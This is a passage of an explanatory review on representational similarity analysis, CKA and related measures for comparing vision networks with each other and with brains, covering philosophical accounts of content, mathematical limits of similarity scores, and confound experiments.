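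Suppose that one vision network responds only to an object's shape and another only to its surface texture. Four images have shape values of 1, 2, 8 and 9, and each image's texture value equals its shape value. If each network's activation is the value of the property it responds to, the two networks produce identical tables of distances between the images, and the correlation between the tables is 1. Dujmović and colleagues have built more realistic networks that rely on different features but have similar geometries. Whether the shape and texture networks share concepts depends on what gives a representation its content.

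On a purely structural account, they do, at least for these images. A defender could reply that the relevant structure includes every possible image. If we add a fifth image with a shape value of 2 and a texture value of 8, the correlation falls to 0.22. But any finite set of images may leave other properties correlated in the same way. We also knew which image to add only because we already suspected that shape and texture were the alternatives.

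A related view is that representations get their content by resembling the structure of the world, in that relations among representations correspond systematically to relations in the domain they represent (Townsend, 2023). But for the original four images, the activations correspond equally well to the shapes and the textures, so resemblance cannot determine which of the two a network represents.

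On a causal-informational account, a state represents whatever reliably causes it or whatever it carries information about. As long as shape and texture always occur together, we can work out both from either network's activation. To get the expected answer, that one network represents shape and the other texture, we have to consider what would happen if one property occurred without the other. We can then distinguish the networks without using the distances, much as Fodor and Lepore suggested for the concept of a dog.

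On use-based accounts, what activations represent depends on how the system uses them. If later layers in two networks use activations to tell cats from cars, the networks may represent the same categories but rely on different evidence. Similarly, two people can share the concept of gold even if one recognises it by weight and the other by colour.

Nicholas Shea's thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, develops Churchland's theory by combining several of these ideas. On Shea's account, a cluster of activations in a hidden layer represents a property that the inputs in that cluster share and that distinguishes them from other inputs. The property also has to be relevant to the network's task and should explain how the network classifies new examples. A network that recognises new cats by their fur could therefore represent fur in a hidden layer and cats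 in its output, but the output's content comes from the people who chose the training labels.

This combined answer is the most useful for studying vision models, because it separates the category a network sorts by from the property it uses to sort. It also means a similarity table is not enough to identify either.

### Grujičić on networks and brains

Neuroscientists often use RSA to compare vision networks with the brain, and some take a good match as evidence that the two recognise objects in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Kievit favour this approach, but in *Representational geometry* (2013) they consider it challenging to link neural activity to what it represents. Grujičić, who reviewed the similarity measures in such studies with Illari, argued in 2024 that a match also does not show which mechanism the network and the brain share.

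The argument assumes that a network explains object recognition only if its important parts correspond to parts of the brain's mechanism. RSA is supposed to show this correspondence, but different measures of distance imply different mechanisms. For example, the responses (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have a correlation distance of 0 and a Euclidean distance of 17.3. Using correlation distance assumes that the overall strength of a response does not help the brain tell objects apart, while using Euclidean distance assumes that it does.

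Grujičić's main example is a study of faces by Ramírez and colleagues (2014). It tested whether neurons in a face-selective brain area each prefer a single viewing angle or respond alike to mirror-image angles, such as 45 degrees to the left and to the right. The data favoured a single preferred angle when compared using correlation distance, but fitted both hypotheses about equally well when compared using Euclidean distance.

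A match does not determine content either, since a network that relies on texture can match a brain that relies on shape. Grujičić concludes that current networks do not explain how the brain recognises objects. They do not even offer a useful account of how it might do so, because their designs include too few biological hypotheses to narrow down the possibilities.

One could reply that experiments can identify the right measure. Grujičić would largely agree, and suggests checking whether networks that score as similar on a measure also make similar mistakes on unusual images, such as silhouettes. Altering the neural activity would be a better test. The uncertainty about mechanisms may therefore be a weakness of current practice rather than a permanent limit of RSA. The uncertainty about content is harder to remove, because no measure of distance can separate shape from texture if the two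 always go together in the images.

### A defence of structural similarity

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, argue that structural similarity is an important part of representation but is not sufficient for it. They start with two classifications. For example, one might sort objects into cars and boats, while the other sorts a network's activation vectors into clusters C and D. Two functions connect them. The first, f∧, takes each type of object to a type of vector, such as cars to cluster C. The second, f∨, takes each vector b back to the object that produced it. The structures match perfectly if, for every vector b and every type of object a:

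f∨(b) is of type a if and only if b is of type f∧(a)

In this example, the object is a car exactly when its vector is in cluster C. Real systems make mistakes, so Mamak and Miłkowski also allow partial matches. At minimum, the condition only has to hold for some vectors and some types. Almost any two classifications would meet this requirement, so the account has to rely mostly on the degree of the match.

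Mamak and Miłkowski's main idea is that the same activations can match several things at once, such as an object's shape and its motion. A system that compares these matches can notice when they conflict. Mamak and Miłkowski therefore require that a representation guide the system's actions and that the system be able to detect errors in it. On their view, if a frog never registers any difference between catching an insect and swallowing a dummy, its "bug detectors" may not represent anything.

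A system that used both shape and texture could detect that the two conflict in the fifth image, but the single-property networks could not. By this standard, those networks would represent nothing unless a later process checked their activations for errors, and an ordinary classifier that only outputs a label may have no such process.

Kohár objects that a system's success depends on the structure of its internal states, so the similarity of those states to the world explains nothing further. Mamak and Miłkowski reply that similarity is a relation between two things and cannot depend on only one of them. They add that the same internal structure can support several classifications, so it cannot determine content by itself. This is a good argument that content depends on the outside world, but it does not show that the similarity itself affects what a network does, because the network's later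 layers receive only the activations.

Mamak and Miłkowski respond to the charge that the patterns RSA finds are mere by-products. They argue that brain responses consistently cluster by category, for example into animate and inanimate things, and consider this too regular to be a coincidence. But if members of a category tend to share both shape and texture, they may cluster whether a system uses shape or texture.

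They accept that RSA alone is incomplete because it shows little about how later processes use the information. For the distance measure, they ask only that researchers apply it consistently. This does not answer Grujičić's objection, because researchers who consistently use correlation distance still assume that overall response strength is irrelevant.

### The problem of exact duplicates

Many things can share a shape, a texture or a category. Individual identity is harder for a similarity account because two things can be exactly alike and still be two things. Suppose that cars A and B are perfect duplicates:

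1. On a pure similarity account, what an activation vector represents depends only on its similarities to other vectors.
2. If someone photographs A and B in the same way and against the same background, both cars produce the same vector, with the same similarities to all other vectors.
3. But representing A is not the same as representing B.

Similarities therefore cannot determine which car the vector represents. In a dissimilarity matrix, the two cars would have identical rows, and swapping their labels would leave the matrix unchanged. Adding more photographs wouldn't distinguish the cars if each photograph of A had an exact counterpart for B.

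Duplicates are not a problem for most categories, because an exact duplicate of a car is also a car. The exceptions are categories that depend on where something came from, such as genuine banknotes, since even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery.

Fodor and Lepore point out that someone may care a great deal which twin they marry, however similar the twins are. Conversely, if the owner of one of two similar objects repaints it, it may look less like its own old photographs than the other object does, but it is still the same object.

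### Location, history and tracking

We can tell the two cars apart by location within one photograph. But if they swap places before the next one, matching by location would lead us to mistake each car for the other.

Even a complete description of where things are relative to each other may not single out one of them. In *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952), the philosopher Max Black imagined a universe containing only two exactly similar spheres. Each sphere is the same distance from another sphere just like it, so no description of their properties and relations applies to only one of them. To represent one in particular, a system would need a direct causal link to it, such as seeing it.

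To recognise an individual later, a system also needs information about that individual's history. The car in a second photograph is car A if a continuous path through space and time connects it to car A in the first. A system might follow the car along this path or use other evidence of the path, such as the time and place of each photograph.

People can track objects in this way even when the objects look the same. In a 1988 experiment by Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm, people kept track of up to five of ten identical-looking moving objects, so they could not have used similarity to work out which ones to follow.

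Tracking also has to affect how the system uses what it learns. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who works on how concepts get their content, emphasises that what we learn about an individual on one occasion often remains true on later ones. If we learn that Xavier knows Greek, we can expect him to know it the next time we meet him. Likewise, a system that learns there is a suitcase in car A should expect to find it when it sees A again, but should not expect one in car B. A classifier that processes each photograph separately cannot do this. Its activations can represent at most that the current image shows a car, not that it is the same car as before.

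## Mathematical results on what similarity matrices reveal

Philosophers disagree about whether a table of similarities can determine what activations represent. Mathematical proofs can settle two narrower questions: whether networks with similar tables can do the same things, and whether networks that do the same things must have similar tables.

### From activations to one score

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has four steps:

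1. Choose a set of inputs, such as n images, and give the same ones to both systems.
2. Record the activation vector that each system produces for each image.
3. For each system separately, compute a similarity or distance for every pair of images. This gives an n by n table, the representational similarity matrix (RSM) or dissimilarity matrix.
4. Correlate the off-diagonal entries of one table with the matching entries of the other.

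Each pair of images counts once. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* compared brain recordings with the layers of a vision network using 24 object conditions, so it had 276 pairs. For the last step, comparing the two sets of distances, Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation when they cannot assume a linear relationship.

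The two-car model shows how much these choices matter. Network 1 is the original model, in which car A from the front is (3, 0, 1, 0). Network 2 makes the car coordinates large and the view coordinates small, so the same picture becomes (1, 0, 3, 0). With both cars photographed from the front and the side, the dot products are:

| Pair of pictures | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A front and A side | 1 | 9 |
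| B front and B side | 1 | 9 |
| A front and B front | 9 | 1 |
| A side and B side | 9 | 1 |
| A front and B side | 0 | 0 |
| A side and B front | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns is −0.32, while the rank correlation is 0.5, so even the sign depends on the type of correlation.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, uses similar tables. One first subtracts the average activation vector from every vector. If K is the table of dot products between the resulting vectors in one network, and L is the table for the other, then

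CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all entries, including the diagonal. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1, and for networks 1 and 2 it is 0.22. This version is linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a version with a nonlinear similarity measure and got similar results in most experiments.

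### Which changes the scores ignore

Some changes to a network's vectors leave these scores unchanged. The table below includes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds weighted sums of one network's units that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's.

| Change to all of one network's vectors | RSA with Euclidean distance | RSA with cosine | Linear CKA | CCA |
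|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect them together | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply them by one positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Add the same vector to each | No effect | Can change | No effect | No effect |
| Apply another invertible linear map, such as stretching one coordinate | Can change | Can change | Can change | No effect |

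RSA is unaffected by rotations only if the measure in step 3 is also unaffected by them. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) states the same condition for its own version of RSA, which adjusts for resemblance among the inputs. Correlation distance, a popular choice for RSA, is affected by rotations. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 0), which changes their correlation distance from 1.5 to 1.

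By a classical result in linear algebra, if two sets of vectors have the same table of dot products, one set is a rotation or reflection of the other. So if two networks' activations for the same images give the same table, a linear readout of one network can extract anything about those images that a linear readout of the other can. The table does not show which units carry the information or how either network responds to other images.

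One reason to use a similarity score that ignores all invertible linear maps, as CCA does, is that a later linear layer can undo them. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score can't distinguish between networks when a layer has at least as many units as there are images. If the images' vectors are linearly independent, some invertible linear map turns any network's vectors into any other's. For example, with 1,000 images and a layer of 1,024 units, a trained network and an untrained one could be scored as perfectly similar.

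They also argue that the scale of activations along different directions is informative. Networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar directions of greatest variation, and a score that ignores scale cannot detect this similarity.

### What CKA implies about linear readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give CKA a more concrete meaning. They compare what a simple later step could read from each network:

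1. Choose a target, which is one number for each image. For example, the target could be 1 for pictures of car A and −1 for pictures of car B.
2. For each network, find the weights that make a linear readout follow the target as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights.
3. Multiply the two readouts image by image and add up the products. The total is large and positive if the readouts agree.
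4. Average the totals over many random targets.

If the target values for different images are uncorrelated and have the same variance, this average is proportional to the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ. Dividing by the same quantity for each network compared with itself gives exactly the CKA score. Penalising the size of the readouts instead of the weights gives a score based on CCA.

A high CKA score therefore constrains what linear readouts can do, but only on average. The penalty on weights also makes the readouts depend mostly on directions in which the activations vary a lot. Suppose network 3 keeps only the two view coordinates of network 1, so that both cars have activations (3, 0) from the front and (0, 3) from the side. Its CKA with network 1 is 0.99, even though network 1 identifies the car perfectly and network 3 can't distinguish the cars.

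*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) avoids this problem by defining similarity without geometry. Two representations are similar if neither adds information about the input beyond what the other provides. By this definition, networks 1 and 2 are similar, although their CKA is 0.22, and networks 1 and 3 are not, although their CKA is 0.99.

Averages over random targets are also not well suited to studying concepts, because a category gives the same target value to many images, whereas the uncorrelated targets behind CKA treat each image independently. Harvey and colleagues derive a more general formula for correlated targets, and formulas for the best and worst target. For networks 1 and 3, the worst score is 0, which occurs when the target separates car A from car B. A researcher interested in object identity could choose that target instead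 of averaging over all possible ones.

Harvey and colleagues also study the Procrustes distance, the distance that remains between two sets of vectors after the first is rotated or reflected to fit the second as closely as possible. With suitable normalisation, if this distance is small, the average difference between the readouts must also be small. The reverse holds only when the difference between the two similarity tables is concentrated in a few dimensions.

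To count these dimensions, they use the participation ratio, R. For a table with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on,

R = (Σ |λᵢ|)² / Σ λᵢ²

If both tables have a trace (the sum of the diagonal) of 1, the average squared difference between readouts is at most 4/R. This limit is 2 when R = 2 but only 0.08 when R = 50, even if the Procrustes distance is as large as possible. Two networks can therefore arrange images quite differently and still support nearly the same readouts on average.

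These results cover linear regression on a fixed set of images. Harvey and colleagues leave for future work both linear classifiers and a full analysis of what happens as the number of images grows.

### When similar outputs imply similar representations

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction, from outputs to representations. They study models that represent each input x with a vector f(x) and each label y with a vector g(y), both with m coordinates. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the label's logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. Many image classifiers and language models have this form.

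An earlier theorem shows that if two models give every label exactly the same probability for every input, then f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A, where f′ belongs to the second model. The theorem requires "diversity", which means that the input vectors and the differences between label vectors each span all m dimensions. There must therefore be more labels than dimensions.

Separately trained models almost never match exactly, so Nielsen and colleagues ask what happens when they come close. They define the squared logit distance d² by adding up the squared differences between the two models' logits over all labels, and averaging over inputs. They then prove that

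mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m μ)

The mean canonical correlation is the average of the correlations that CCA finds, and it equals 1 if the two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other. The quantity μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their m main directions. With m = 10, μ = 0.5 and d² = 0.5, the mean correlation must be at least 0.9. If μ is 0.05 instead, the lower bound is 0, which is uninformative.

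Concepts that a linear probe can read from one model also carry over to the other. If a probe recovers a concept's probabilities exactly from f(x), the best probe on f′(x) has an error of at most ½‖A‖²d². Here A is a different matrix, which expresses the probe's weights as combinations of the label vectors. If the concept lies in a direction that barely affects the labels, ‖A‖ can be large, which makes the guarantee weak.

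Closeness in logits is a stricter condition than closeness in probabilities. Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a "teacher" by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. KL divergence gives little weight to very unlikely labels. If one model gives "boat" a probability of one in a million for a picture of a car, and another gives it one in a billion, the difference may add almost nothing to their KL divergence, but the log-probabilities differ by 6.9. Models can therefore have almost the same probabilities but very different representations.

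A minimum probability τ for every label restores a guarantee:

d² ≤ (4 log(τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 1,000 labels, τ can be at most 0.001, which makes the multiplier about 190,000. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

Their experiments show that the difference matters. They trained teacher models to recognise 33 classes of birds and 33 attributes, such as crest colour, from images processed by DINOv2. They then trained student models to match a teacher's class outputs by minimising either the KL divergence or the absolute or squared differences between logits. The table gives averages over 25 students of each kind, five for each of five teachers.

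| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Random guessing would identify about 3% of the attributes. The KL students therefore named birds slightly better than their teachers did, but had lost nearly all of the attribute information that a linear probe could recover. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the mean canonical correlation was 0.52 for KL students and about 0.76 for both kinds of logit students.

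The theorems apply only to the final vectors before the output. Under the diversity condition, every direction in those vectors affects the outputs, but hidden layers may contain a lot of information that doesn't. The condition also fails for many image classifiers, such as one with 1,000 labels and final vectors of 1,024 coordinates. Because the theorems match the two models' vectors only up to an invertible linear map, the models can still have different cosines and a low CKA score, as networks 1 and 2 do.

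### The elephant in the hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much a network's hidden representations can vary without changing the function it computes. They studied networks with two linear layers, which turn an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. These networks are much simpler than a vision transformer, but one can write down every combination of weights that minimises their training error.

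The main source of freedom is that the second layer can undo any invertible matrix Q applied to the first:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Multiplying each hidden vector by an invertible matrix Q turns the table of dot products between them from HᵀH into HᵀQᵀQH, where the columns of H are the original hidden vectors. The table stays the same if Q is a rotation, but most invertible matrices change it. The hidden layer can also carry input information that the task does not need, as long as the second layer cancels its effect.

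To demonstrate this, Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. The inputs are random vectors, and the outputs mark the groups that contain each item. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant. The resulting RSM has a clear structure that is unrelated to the hierarchy.

Networks with identical RSMs can also compute different functions, because changing only the second layer alters a network's function without affecting its hidden vectors or RSM.

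**Solutions with a unique RSM.** The freedom disappears if the network also keeps certain numbers as small as possible. Suppose that a network has to pass on one number for the view and another for the car. Its first layer multiplies them by a and b, and its second layer divides them by a and b. The sum of the squared weights is

a² + 1/a² + b² + 1/b²

This sum is smallest, at 4, when a and b are both 1. Making the view three times as strong as the car, with a = 3 and b = 1, raises it to about 11.1. So minimising the weights fixes the relative scale that was arbitrary in the two-car model.

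Braun and colleagues prove that all solutions with the smallest total squared weights have the same RSM, as do all solutions that minimise the squared hidden activations plus the squared second-layer weights. These two RSMs usually differ, so two networks that compute the same function can get an imperfect RSA score if each minimises a different quantity.

In both of these minimum-norm cases, the formulas imply that two training inputs have the same hidden vector exactly when the network gives them the same output. Identical vectors therefore show that the network treats the inputs as the same, but only in the sense its training task defines. If the task is only to label cars as cars, two different cars get identical hidden vectors, which is evidence that the network puts them in the same category, not that it treats them as the same individual car.

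Braun and colleagues also simulated networks whose weights changed continuously while their functions stayed the same. Without a minimum-norm condition, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether the compared networks had the same function or different ones. Imposing the condition made the scores stable.

**Noise and generalisation.** Why might a network prefer one of these solutions? Braun and colleagues considered three possible pressures:

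| Pressure | What it depends on | Does it fix the RSM? |
|---|---|---|
| Low error on new data | The product W₂W₁ | No |
| Robustness to noise in the input | The size of the product W₂W₁ | No |
| Robustness to noise in the weights | The sizes of the hidden activations and of W₂ separately | Yes |

Input noise passes through both layers, so its effect is the same however the network splits the computation between them. Noise in the second layer's weights multiplies the hidden activations, so larger activations lead to larger errors. Noise in the first layer's weights causes larger errors when the second layer's weights are large. Networks that have to tolerate both kinds of weight noise therefore do best with small hidden activations and small second-layer weights. This leads to a unique RSM, which good performance on new images does not guarantee.

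Braun and colleagues could not characterise every solution for nonlinear networks, so they constructed examples. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on the MNIST handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and its RSM came to reflect the digit classes. They then adjusted the network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same, though its exact outputs could change.

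In another test, they used three kinds of change that preserve the outputs exactly: rescaling hidden units, duplicating them, and adding units that do not affect the output. These changes could also produce an RSM unrelated to the task. Across networks trained from eight random starting points, they made test accuracy more sensitive to weight noise but not to input noise, much as the linear theory predicts. Duplicating units increased this sensitivity less than the other two changes did because it averages out some of the noise.

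The elephant examples show which RSMs are compatible with a network's outputs, not which ones training usually produces. The MNIST network had a sensible RSM until the researchers changed it. Braun and colleagues point out that ordinary training may favour low-norm solutions, which would make real RSMs more informative than they are in the worst cases.

### Four neurons that decode perfectly

However, keeping weights and activations small does not always determine the geometry. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) give an example with four neurons that respond to a direction θ on a circle. For instance, θ could be the angle from which a camera photographs a car.

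Each neuron has a preferred direction. Its response is the cosine of the angle between θ and that direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The four preferred directions are φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°, so changing φ rotates all the tuning curves (the neurons' responses at each angle) together. The responses to views at 0° and 90° are:

| φ | View at 0° | View at 90° | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
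| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 15° | (0.97, 0, 0, 0.26) | (0.26, 0.97, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

For φ between 0° and 90°, the first view gives (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ) and the second gives (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product, sin φ cos φ.

A linear readout can recover the viewing angle perfectly for any φ. The first neuron's response minus the third's is cos(θ − φ), and the second's minus the fourth's is sin(θ − φ). Together they determine θ − φ, and rotating the result by φ gives θ.

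The scores for whole networks change as well. For views at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, the networks with φ = 0° and φ = 45° have an RSA correlation of 0.59 and a CKA of 0.86. These networks tell the front and side views apart equally well, but someone comparing the two networks might conclude that one separates those views more sharply.

Over the full circle, changing φ leaves the set of activation vectors the same but assigns them to different angles. Unlike the arbitrary rescaling that Braun and colleagues studied, it does not stretch the activations or make any neuron more active overall. If all angles are equally common, a penalty on activity is therefore the same for every φ.

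Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version of this result. They consider transformations of the inputs, such as rotations, that leave the inputs' overall distribution unchanged. Shifting a network's responses in the corresponding way does not change its best possible performance on any task that respects the symmetry. The RSM stays the same only if the shift amounts to a rotation or reflection of the activation vectors, which is true by design in some networks but not in most.

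Noise in the responses does not usually help to determine φ, but a task can determine it if some angles matter more than others. For example, a network that only has to recognise upright cars need not treat all image rotations equally.

**When the effect disappears.** More neurons usually reduce the problem. If n neurons each respond to half the circle, and n is a multiple of four, the largest change in cosine similarity between any two views is

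(2/n) tan(180°/n)

This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for sixteen. The effect remains large even in a large network if each neuron responds to only a narrow range of angles, because few neurons then overlap at any point.

Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In one simulation, noisy training aligned 15 neurons into four directions, and φ and the RSM then kept drifting. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of the 15. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth expect the number of neurons needed to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the inputs can vary.

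**Images and pretrained models.** To test whether this happens with images, they trained 1,000 small autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. They estimated φ for each trained network from its units' responses, and analysed the networks with 15 active units. The similarity between two images 25 degrees apart correlated with the absolute value of φ (0.76), but reconstruction error did not (0.03). CKA between pairs of networks fell steeply as the difference in φ grew, with a correlation of −0.91. Ordinary training had therefore produced networks that performed equally well but differed as measured by CKA.

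They also gave rotated images to three pretrained vision models: ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and a small version of DINOv2. For each model, they shifted the starting angle of its similarity table and compared the result with the original table. In all three models, CKA changed with the size of the shift.

This is much weaker evidence than the autoencoder result, because the shifted tables did not come from separately trained networks with equal performance, and rotations are probably not all equivalent for recognising objects in ordinary photographs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present the test only as proof that the effect can occur in such models, not as an estimate of how common or important it is.

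### Which inferences the proofs rule out

One counterexample is enough to make an inference invalid in general, but extra assumptions can sometimes repair it:

| Inference | Counterexample | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| High CKA, so both networks can identify the same objects | Network 3, which cannot distinguish the cars | Agreement between readouts trained to identify those objects |
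| Low CKA, so the networks contain different information | Networks 1 and 2, or the four neurons with different values of φ | Evidence that no transformation of one network's vectors recovers the other's |
| Same outputs, so similar RSMs | The elephant | In two-layer linear networks, solutions that minimise the same norm |
| Similar probabilities, so the same linearly readable concepts | The students trained on KL divergence | Close logits, along with labels that vary enough in every direction |
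| Same RSM, so the same function | Two networks that differ only in their second layer | Evidence about how later layers use the activations |

These conditions are hard to check in a large vision model. For example, it is difficult to verify that a trained transformer has reached a minimum-norm solution, and the theorem that makes this condition useful applies only to networks with two linear layers. It is easier to test the readout of interest, such as by checking whether it identifies car A from both the front and the side.

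The proofs also don't establish how often similarity scores mislead, which can only be found by measuring trained networks. Training might almost never produce an elephant, in which case RSMs could be a good guide to function in most networks even though the general inference is invalid. Or a mild version of the problem might be common, as it was among the autoencoders trained on rotated characters.

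## Experiments in which the right answer is known in advance

Researchers can test a similarity score on trained networks by controlling the training data so that they know which properties each network uses, then computing the score without using that knowledge. If two networks that use different properties get a high score, or two networks that do the same tasks get a low one, the score is a poor guide to what those networks have in common. Because the researchers set up these cases deliberately, the experiments can show that an error happens in trained networks, but not how common it is in ordinary ones.

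### Networks that look for a single pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) ran four studies of this kind in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. The first used two formulas instead of neural networks. One formula calculates the similarity of two points from only the distance between them, and the other from only the angle between them, as cosine similarity does.

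Dujmović and colleagues applied both systems to two sets of points. In dataset A, the points for birds and bicycles form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1). In dataset B, the points for dogs and aeroplanes form clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The cluster centres are 9.9 apart in both datasets, but the cosine between them is 0.25 in A and 1 in B. System 2 can therefore separate the clusters in A but not in B. The two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated for A and only weakly correlated for B, although neither system had changed. The researchers call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and the correlation's dependence on the dataset a "modulation effect".

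The second study used VGG-16, a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring pixels through small learned filters. It had already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained it further on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and then did the following:

1. They measured the distances between the classes in this normal network's activations, which gave a 10 by 10 dissimilarity matrix.
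2. They chose a pixel position for each class. In the "positive" condition, classes that were far apart in the matrix had pixels that were far apart in the image, with a rank correlation above 0.9. In the other two conditions, the correlation was either close to zero or negative.
3. They added the pixel to every image of its class and trained new networks on the altered images.
4. They computed RSA scores between the new networks and the normal one, using 50 test images with and without the pixels.

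The normal network did not use the pixels. The new networks classified the test images perfectly with the pixels and no better than chance without them, so they must have relied on the pixels alone. The table compares the new networks with the normal one.

| Test images | Do both networks classify well? | Do they use the same features? | RSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pixels, positive condition | Yes | No | Near the score of two normal networks |
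| With pixels, other conditions | Yes | No | Much lower |
| Without pixels, all conditions | No | No | Low |

The first two rows have the same answers in the middle columns but very different scores. The only planned difference between them was the position of the pixels. The score therefore followed the arrangement of the classes in activation space, not the networks' success at the task or the features they used.

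If the pixel networks had kept the normal network's features and differed only in the final classifier, the networks in the other two conditions should also have scored highly, but they did not.

### From pixels to brain recordings

The third study used recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images from eight categories, including boats, cars and faces. Dujmović and colleagues added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each image and trained networks from scratch on the altered images. When the patch positions matched the distances between categories in the monkeys' brains, these networks scored as high on similarity to the brain data as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered images. Networks trained with other patch positions scored significantly lower.

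The monkeys never saw the patches, because the recordings came from an earlier experiment. The researchers also used those recordings to decide where to put the patches. A high score was therefore possible, but only with a confound that the researchers had fitted to the brain data.

The fourth study needed no such fitting. It used photographs of human and animal faces and bodies, and of natural and artificial objects. The researchers placed the pixels by hand to follow this hierarchy, with pixels for living things close together and pixels for faces closer still. On 92 test images, the resulting networks matched recordings from human IT cortex as well as a normally trained network did, and better than networks with randomly placed pixels did.

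This makes the problem more plausible for natural images, where dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship. Dujmović and colleagues call the mistaken inference "probable", but they also acknowledge, more cautiously, that their studies cannot show whether such confounds explain published scores.

A confound could also affect tests of individual identity. If a photographer always parks car A on gravel and car B on asphalt, a network that recognises the cars and a network that recognises the ground could have identical similarity tables.

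### Choosing images that separate the rivals

Someone who thinks that similarities determine content could accept the match in the positive condition as genuine, but the modulation effect means that the match holds only for some images. A more practical reply is to choose better images. Dujmović and colleagues agree, and they say their results are not a case against RSA itself. They consider it useful for comparing a system with tables that each express a clear hypothesis, such as one based only on image brightness. They also recommend testing on more varied datasets and running controlled experiments that change one property at a time. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, also calls for altering images to remove the confounds. Statistical corrections help less here, because a researcher cannot adjust for a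 confound that nobody has identified.

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, developed a way to generate suitable images automatically. The team included Kriegeskorte, who helped introduce RSA, but they did not present the method as a reply to Dujmović and colleagues. They compared six versions of VGG-16 as models of how people judge the similarity of faces. The versions had learned different tasks, such as classifying objects, identifying faces, or "inverse rendering" (recovering the settings a graphics program used to draw a face).

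The method treats each model in turn as the true one and asks how clearly the data would reveal it. For a given set of faces, the model's advantage x is

x = (how well another copy of the model predicts its similarities) − (how well the best rival does)

An algorithm then adjusts the faces to maximise the average of −e^(−10x) over the models. This formula penalises mistakes more than it rewards success. Raising x from 0 to 0.1 improves the value by 0.63, but lowering it from 0 to −0.1 worsens the value by 1.72. The algorithm therefore concentrates on models that would otherwise be confused with one another.

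Simulations identified the true model more often with these "controversial" faces than with random faces or faces chosen to cover a wide range of differences. The advantage was largest when the simulated data contained noise. Golan and colleagues then asked 90 people, 30 for each set, to arrange pairs of faces by dissimilarity. With the random and wide-ranging sets, no model predicted the judgements significantly better than all the others. With the controversial set, the inverse-rendering network did, and a second controversial set gave the same result. But this network had an advantage because it had been trained on faces from the same graphics model that produced the test faces.

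*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) also reports that controversial faces separate models well. Each layer's predicted similarities were clearly different from those of every layer of every other model. Some layers of the same model, mostly at similar depths, made predictions that were hard to tell apart.

However, the method can only distinguish between the models that researchers include. If the brain uses a feature that all of these models lack, even the best one will be wrong.

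More data may not be enough to identify which model produced a set of judgements. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulated judgements about triplets of items from each of several known models and checked whether the evaluation picked the model that had produced them. The evaluation was right less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets. Flexible evaluations first fit each model to the data, and Golan and colleagues point out that this extra freedom makes models harder to tell apart.

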